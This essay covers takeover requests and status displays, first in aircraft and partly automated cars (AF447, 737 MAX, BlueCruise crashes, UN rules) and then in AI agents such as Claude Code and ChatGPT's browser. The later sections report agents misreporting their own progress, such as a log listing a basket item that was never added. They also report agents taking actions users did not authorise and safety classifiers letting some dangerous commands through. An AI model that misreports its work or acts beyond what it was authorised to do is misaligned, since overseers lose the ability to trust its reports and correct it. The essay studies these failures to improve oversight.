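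The crew received a lot of information in that time, but some of it was wrong or contradictory. The speed displays gave false readings for up to about a minute. Fault messages appeared one after another, but none showed that the measured speeds disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot which way to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. The BEA thought the flight director's commands might have encouraged the pilot to keep raising the nose.

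The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which made it seem as if the nose should have stayed up.

The crew needed to know that the speed readings were unreliable and that holding the usual nose angle and engine power would keep the aircraft flying. Simply making the list of messages shorter or longer would not have solved the problem. A single message telling them both things would have been more useful than what the screens showed, even though it contained less information. To produce it, the computers would have had to recognise the common cause of several symptoms, which is harder than reporting each symptom as it appears.

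The BEA also found that the crew had not practised handling this problem at high altitude. Training could have given them a first response that didn't depend on a diagnosis. Such a response works in cruise because one pilot has time to hold the aircraft steady while the other finds the cause. It would work for a driver at 130 km/h only if it were as simple as gripping the wheel and braking.

### The 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

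Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked information about the aircraft itself. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 shortly after take-off. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

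In its 2019 report, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the user model left out a change that the machine could make on its own. The captain stopped MCAS more than twenty times with the trim switches on his control column, but each time it could start again five seconds after he released them.

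Boeing had reasoned that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because the symptoms would resemble a runaway tail trim, for which they already had a procedure. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. The argument has some merit. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had handled the same fault by switching off the electric trim, without knowing that MCAS existed.

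But Boeing's assumed response time was too optimistic because it relied on a single clear symptom. The same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and made the two pilots' speed and height displays disagree. MCAS moved the tail in bursts of up to about nine seconds, which looked different from the continuous movement of a runaway stabilizer. The crew had to pick out one problem among several while flying by hand at low altitude.

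Describing MCAS in the manual might have saved the Lion Air flight, but it wouldn't have been enough in general. Boeing and the US aviation regulator warned airlines about the fault in November 2018. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the forces on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died about six minutes after take-off.

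Boeing later changed MCAS as well as the manual. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't overpower the pilot's control column. With those limits, a pilot who doesn't recognise MCAS still has a good chance of keeping control.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise also had a limit that its manual didn't state. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two crashes in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself hands-free at Level 2.

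On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in Philadelphia was travelling at 72.4 mph where roadworks had reduced the limit to 45 mph. It hit a car whose driver had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down vehicle, apparently to help. The drivers of both stopped vehicles died. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or swerved.

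In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. BlueCruise alerted the driver to watch the road 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before it. He must have looked away for at least five continuous seconds before each alert. At the later alert, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needed 93 metres to stop, so he still had roughly five seconds to see the Honda and start braking.

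The driver spent most of the last five seconds looking at the screen that showed directions to a charging station. According to the gaze record, he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB gives about one second. BlueCruise restarted its five-second timer whenever it detected a forward glance of 0.2 seconds, so he received no further alert. The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

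In most respects, the alert matched the design that experiments support for a takeover request. It combined sound with a visual message, required one simple action and came eight seconds before the impact. But the car issued it in response to the driver's eyes, regardless of the Honda, and a glance was enough to clear it. The driver could not tell that this alert mattered more than the one 21 seconds earlier, after which nothing had happened.

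The Philadelphia driver had received a similar alert 26 seconds before the impact. For the last five seconds, the system recorded her as looking through the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. Its camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone between her eyes and the road. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired.

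Her speed removed most of the time she had to react. The bend limited the view of the stopped car to about 160 metres, which is 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45. Allowing for braking distance, a driver at 71 mph would have had to start braking within 2.4 seconds of the car coming into view, which is less than the average takeover time. At 45 mph, the driver would have had 6.3 seconds. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of her and may have hidden them for part of this time.

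### A request needs a trigger

In the Philadelphia crash, the car's combined camera and radar data registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. Even a perfectly worded takeover request based on this detection would have left the driver 0.4 seconds to respond, and the shortest average response time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 0.69 seconds.

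Changing the words, sound or display can't fix this, because the machine issues a takeover request only after it detects a situation it can't handle. If it doesn't detect the hazard, the time budget for a request is zero. A fuller status display wouldn't have helped either, because it would have correctly shown that hands-free driving was active.

Part of this blindness was deliberate. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for a stationary vehicle even if the sensors have detected one. (A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving.) At that speed the system has to classify objects from further away, and it can misclassify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car. Ford worried that needless sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The risk is real, and drivers would also learn to override a car that often braked for bridges.

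But the owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit. It warned in general terms that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system. A driver who had seen the car slow down from 50 mph for a stopped queue could reasonably expect it to do the same from 75. In effect the cruise control had two modes with the same symbol, and it switched between them at a speed the driver hadn't been told about.

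It isn't clear that this omission caused either crash. The Texas car did not record whether it had detected the Honda, and the Philadelphia car detected the other vehicle too late for cruise control to help at any speed. Emergency braking is a separate system without the 65 mph cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB it did not expect the current generation to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. Both drivers had also taken their eyes off the road, against the manual's instruction to watch it at all times.

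Adding the 65 mph limit to the manual would therefore be honest but probably not very effective. Displaying it would be little better, since the notice would stay on for most of a motorway journey and drivers would stop noticing it. Ford could instead have removed the mode by ending hands-free driving at 65 mph. It allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, even though above 65 the car no longer reacted to one of the worst hazards on a motorway. A lower limit would make the system less attractive on roads where traffic moves at 70, and it wouldn't guarantee that the car detected everything below 65.

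The NTSB names the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, citing distraction and overreliance on the automation, along with alcohol in Philadelphia. It lists the Texas car's inability to detect the Honda and, in Philadelphia, Ford's poor integration of speed control as contributing factors. Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That statement doesn't address criticism of the design, because it can be true of a system that worked as designed. The US road-safety regulator still had three BlueCruise investigations open when the report came out, according to the journalist David Shepardson.

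As long as the car can fail to detect a stopped vehicle, only the driver can be relied on to notice one, so driver monitoring has to work. The NTSB wants Ford's BlueCruise system to add up short distractions over a longer period and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The agency also wants emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is active, since drivers could switch the braking off.

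It also recommends tighter limits on speed. Ford's optional speed-limit function let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit, and the car's map still gave 55 mph for the roadworks in Philadelphia. Unless the camera had read the temporary signs, the function would have allowed 75 mph. A firm cap at 45 mph would have given this driver more time without requiring her to read or understand anything, but the car would have needed an up-to-date limit.

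### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, which governs Level 3 lane keeping, originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

Its rules on timing depend on what the car can foresee. Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue a takeover request early enough to stop in time if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, it must issue the request when it detects the event. It must then normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a stop. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

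The car is thus meant to cope for ten seconds, even if a hazard is closer than that. This is better than a fixed warning time because a driver who responds slowly isn't left with an uncontrolled car. But it works only if the car can detect and handle hazards alone in the meantime, which the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia could not do.

At higher speed, the car travels farther while it waits for the driver and while it brakes. If it keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest deceleration the regulation normally allows in the fallback, it needs 201 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 524 metres from 130 km/h. It may slow down during the wait, which would shorten both distances.

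The regulation also requires a signal that the system is active, placed near the driver's line of sight to the road or on the rim of the steering wheel, where the driver can notice it at the edge of their vision. A takeover request must combine a picture of hands on a wheel with a sound or vibration, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. The required content is close to a short command, and the car doesn't have to explain why it is asking.

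UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It sets no comparable lead time because the driver is supposed to be ready throughout. The car must show whether the assistance is active or available, check that the driver remains engaged, and give escalating warnings if the driver does not. If the driver still doesn't react, the car must make a controlled stop.

This makes the check on the driver the central safeguard at Level 2. The regulation calls for a warning after the driver looks away for about five seconds, the same threshold BlueCruise used in Texas. At 120 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in that time. A shorter limit would catch more distraction but also interrupt drivers who are checking a junction sign or a mirror. Counting repeated glances, as the NTSB recommends, addresses the pattern seen in Texas without such a strict limit on each glance. The United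 States has no equivalent requirement for Level 2 cars.

### Stopping in a live lane

If the driver doesn't respond, the car can stop automatically, but it may stop in a traffic lane. This is fairly harmless in a jam, where traffic is slow and other drivers expect to stop, but dangerous on a fast, nearly empty motorway, where they don't expect a stopped car. The original 60 km/h limit in Regulation No. 157 was therefore a sensible place to begin.

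The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, which each began with a vehicle stopped in a lane at night, show what can happen next. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car that stops itself to switch on its hazard lights. In San Antonio, police found the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash, though the other drivers didn't recall seeing them. In Philadelphia, a passing driver saw flashing lights on the stopped car. Such lights help attentive drivers, but the drivers approaching the stopped vehicles in these cases weren't attentive.

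Automated cars could create this hazard for one another even when each works as designed. If one car stops in its lane because its driver is asleep, the car behind it may be using a cruise control that, at speeds above 65 mph, ignores stationary vehicles.

BlueCruise's fallback reduces this risk a little. If the driver ignores every alert, the car brakes to 10 km/h if it detects the lane markings and has no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if it can't detect the markings. A car at 10 km/h is nearly as slow as a stopped one, but a following car's sensors should at least register that it is moving.

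Moving to the hard shoulder or an exit would be much safer than stopping in the lane or driving on, and the newer version of Regulation No. 157 allows lane changes. It is also the most demanding option, because a car that has just reached its limits has to cross other lanes without help. If a sensor has failed, stopping in the lane may be all the car can do safely. If it didn't stop, it would continue at 130 km/h with automation that has reached its limits and a driver who may be unconscious. Stopping is less risky than that, but much worse than asking the driver to take over earlier.

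### Status beforehand, a short command at the end

One proposal for fast vehicles is to show the car's status continuously while it drives itself, then give only one short command at the moment of takeover. Drivers would build up their understanding when they had time to spare, so the command wouldn't have to explain anything.

The second half of the proposal is sound. At 130 km/h a vehicle travels 144 metres during a four-second spoken message, and the experiments on request content suggest that much of the detail brings little benefit.

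The continuous display is harder to design well, because drivers may look at it instead of the road. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. A tablet showed the type of road, the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car perceived its surroundings (excellent, medium or poor). The researchers had kept the display simple to avoid distraction. The drivers had no other task and were supposed to stay focused on driving, yet they looked at the tablet for long stretches while the car drove itself.

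These stretches are not necessarily harmful at Level 3, where the driver might otherwise be doing something less useful. At Level 2 they would defeat the purpose, because a driver studying the display isn't watching the road. The takeover also draws drivers' eyes inside the car. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. After a takeover request, the share going to the instrument panel rose temporarily to 40%. If the status display is there, some drivers will read it when they should be looking at the road.

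A continuous display should therefore need no reading. A coloured light at the edge of the driver's vision, for example, could show who has to watch the road, and would separate the two levels more clearly than a small symbol does. Details such as the distance to the motorway exit can appear on a screen at Level 3, while there are minutes left. A rating such as "medium" is less useful, because it doesn't tell the driver what to do differently.

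Any change that gives the driver a new task needs a sound, even if the light also changes colour. Otherwise the design would depend on drivers noticing a mode change that makes no sound.

With those conditions, the proposal suits planned takeovers well and sudden ones moderately well, provided the car detects the problem. It doesn't help with a hazard the car hasn't detected. The driver's safety then depends on watching the road and travelling slowly enough to react, and a calm, continuous sign that everything is working may make the driver less likely to do so.

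## Handing work between people and AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or clicking through a website. When it needs a decision from a person, it can usually stop and wait for hours, which a car at 130 km/h can't do. But a driver taking back control can look at the road, while a person returning to an agent learns what has happened almost entirely from the screen, and the agent wrote much of the text on it.

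| Event | Who starts it | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Agent | The person decides on one action |
| Automatic approval | Person, through a setting | Software decides on each action, or nobody does |
| Clarifying question | Agent | The person makes one choice, and the agent keeps the rest of the task |
| Interruption | Person | The person stops the agent and redirects it or does the work |
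| Browser takeover | Either | The person operates the browser and then gives it back |

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has permission modes that set which actions it can take without asking, according to *Choose a permission mode*. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews these actions in the user's place. Another mode skips the permission prompts altogether.

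Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. The user has to start reviewing when the agent is already in difficulty, perhaps without having followed the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program ends if no user is connected. Bainbridge gave similar advice for any process that can be stopped with little loss.

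In a terminal, one key combination steps through the agent's permission modes, and the status bar shows the current one. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the first press from auto switches to Manual, the second to a mode that accepts file edits, and the third to a planning mode. Because the same keys select all these modes, a user who wants Manual but presses twice instead of once lets the agent edit files without asking.

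Manual mode can also be less strict than its name suggests. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and some rules are broad enough to allow any Python script, which can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the classifier reviews the commands, but the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a user with such a rule switches to Manual to be careful during a delicate step, scripts that the classifier would have reviewed in Auto mode now run without review. The user misunderstands what "manual" means, even though the status bar shows the correct mode. A notice that lists the restored rules when the user switches would correct this misunderstanding.

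The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for Anthropic's browser agent: Manual, Auto and Skip. In Auto, software checks each action, while in Skip nothing does. The user sees few prompts in Auto and none in Skip, so they can't tell from a lack of prompts whether anything is checking the agent.

### Taking over a browser

OpenAI's ChatGPT Work operates a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it asks by default before visiting a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under all these settings, it is designed to ask again before an action that is hard to reverse or commits the user to something, such as making a payment on an approved site.

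When a site requires a password, the browser pauses and the user types it into a form hidden from the model. If the agent gets stuck, it prompts the user to take over, and the user can also request a link to take over at any time. In July 2026, OpenAI's browser instead stopped the task at a sign-in or payment. That was easier to understand but ruled out much of the work people would want to delegate.

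A takeover request is useless if the user can't act on it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over when the interface was frozen or the login panel had not appeared. The feature worked better on a phone. This was one person's test a day after the launch, and failures only stalled the task.

After a user takes over the browser to sign in and hands control back, the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Tasks can also continue after the user turns off the computer. Someone who signs in so that the agent can compare electricity tariffs therefore also gives later tasks access to that account. OpenAI's confirmation step should still catch a payment, but the user needs to know both what the agent is doing now and which accounts are still signed in.

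The agent can also lose track of what the person did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier agent, now withdrawn, that took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. This protected passwords, but if the user removed something from a shopping basket, the agent had to inspect the page again to notice the change. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, so ChatGPT is less likely to miss what the user did.

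### What users do

Anthropic studied its own users in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. The main figures are the company's own, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of work steps.

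Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer use them to refuse actions, so some interruptions may replace refusals. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may reflect users adjusting settings to their taste. The default has since changed, so users who now start in auto mode may not have decided to trust the agent.

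On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Like a car's takeover requests, these questions come only when the system detects a problem.

Figures from outside the company also show that people don't always review the result. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 agent-written changes that projects on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no recorded human reviewer. The share with a reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, another programming agent, though the sample is small. The count would also miss any review by the person who ran the agent before they submitted the code.

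Organisations that deploy agents often limit how long they run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Whether permission prompts work

In Anthropic's figures from August, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

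Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, one prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught six that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have blocked only 943.

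The testers had no code of their own at stake, and developers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

Supporters of fewer prompts argue that people will pay more attention to the rest. The experiment partly supports this, since testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early in a session they let through roughly five in six, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The dangerous prompt also differed from the harmless ones only in its text. Showing fewer prompts may not help much unless the serious ones also look different and explain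 the consequences, which the experiment didn't test.

Plans seem to get more scrutiny. A person sees a plan while they still remember what they wanted, and one decision covers many steps. But people may also reject a plan over taste, so the 39% doesn't show they would spot a dangerous one. A plan also can't cover everything the agent might do when it meets an obstacle.

Automatic review also makes mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through (Willison 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In an earlier internal test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger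 but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How much of the record people need

If people can't review every action, they might review the finished work instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise the work while it is under way.

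*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how a review can fail even when the reviewer is active. Thirty-six people completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. The table shows what happened in the 71 tasks of this kind that had usable results.

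| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. They failed to fix the other 43, but in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

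In one task, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. The message "All checks passed" was true, but it led people to stop looking. Adding "but none includes a refund" would have shown them where to look. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems point out untested requirements in this way, but did not test the idea.

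A visible failure made people more careful, perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task done correctly came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) varied the display of Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft, where most of them worked. Each of their three studies had 12 participants. The agent's full record listed every action with explanations and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they still missed errors. In six runs of a task comparing aquarium ticket prices, the agent failed to find the child's price and estimated it instead. Only three of the six users noticed.

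The researchers then tried shorter summaries. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and the agent's assumptions, although they took longer with the list and each design had different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A summary of steps encourages this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number off a page.

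The final study compared the full record with a version that added the list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the relevant evidence.

| Measure | Full record | With the added list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence was only just statistically significant. The longer display helped people navigate, but in this small study it did not help them find more errors.

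### An agent that writes its own report

Unlike a car's warning lamp, which can be wrong but only responds to a sensor, an AI agent writes its status report and chooses which facts to mention. Its candour and choice of detail are therefore part of the interface.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant asked for extra items with a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two. The list added in the final study had the same weakness. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

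In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier that reviews an agent's actions sees only those actions and the user's messages. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was more accurate this way than when it also saw the agent's explanations and the results of the actions. People might need more context than a classifier does, but the finding suggests that an approval prompt should show the user's request next to the exact action, with the agent's justification available separately.

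People can review much less of an AI agent's work when it reliably flags doubtful results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. One likely reason is that the second system indicated more accurately which results needed checking.

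Agents act too quickly for complete reports to be practical. In Anthropic's February study, the longest-running sessions ran for more than 45 minutes without stopping. If an agent acts every ten seconds for 45 minutes and describes each action in 30 words, it produces 8,100 words, which take more than half an hour to read. Someone watching live falls behind whenever the agent speeds up, and may try to stop an action that has already finished. The agent therefore has to wait for the person before taking any action that can't be undone.

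### Heuristics for joint activity

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for designing machines that share work with people. The rules, drawn from 120 articles and revised after 21 practitioners tried them, support detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, seeing another's perspective and coordinating. The trial tested whether designers could use the rules, but not whether the resulting designs prevent errors.

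Several principles of display design apply to AI agents. Important signals should be easy to tell apart from others, so a prompt to delete a database shouldn't look like a prompt to list files. Data should form patterns that make anything unexpected stand out. For example, a report could group changed files by location, so that a single change outside the project is obvious. Data also needs context, and "14 tests passed" means more next to "2 skipped".

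Jalaeian and colleagues also match the display to the situation, with icons, categories and pop-up messages for simple, predictable conditions, and continuous information that is always present for complex, uncertain ones. By this rule, a single "working" symbol is enough for an agent renaming files, but an agent changing a live system needs a display that always shows what it has touched and what is still under way.

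### A hand-back message in two versions

Suppose a shop owner has asked an agent to move customer records to a new database. The agent stops because some records look like duplicates. A short message might read:

> Almost all records moved and all tests passed. What should happen to the duplicates?

A fuller version could be:

> I'm waiting for you to decide whether to merge 212 records that look like duplicates or keep both. I have copied 18,240 of 18,452 records, and the old database is unchanged. The tests counted records but did not compare their contents. I assumed that phone numbers without a country code are British. A job that copies new orders every five minutes is still running. I'm allowed to write to the new database without asking.

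Everything in the short message is true, but the message would be the same whether or not the copying job was running. An owner who thinks the agent has stopped might start correcting the new database by hand while the job is writing to it. The short message therefore fails the correctness test for displays, because it doesn't distinguish between two situations that call for different actions.

The message has to include the decision the agent needs from the owner, what is still running, and what the agent may do before the owner replies. It also has to include any assumption or missing check that could change the owner's next step, and anything the agent has done that the owner can't undo. If nothing is running, the message should state that, because otherwise the owner can't tell whether the agent left the information out. The message could omit the exact number of copied records, the order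 of the steps and the reasons for them, provided the owner can open the full record.

The fuller version takes about 20 seconds to read, which would be far too long for a sudden takeover in a car, but here the remaining work can wait. The question comes first, so an owner who reads only one line still learns that the agent needs an answer.

The software that runs the agent should write the lines on active jobs and current permissions, because it can list these directly and avoid errors like the one about the pizza order. The agent has to report many of its assumptions itself, but it may leave out any it hasn't recognised as assumptions. The owner should therefore be able to open a few copied records beside the originals, where a wrongly added country code would be visible even if the message didn't mention it.
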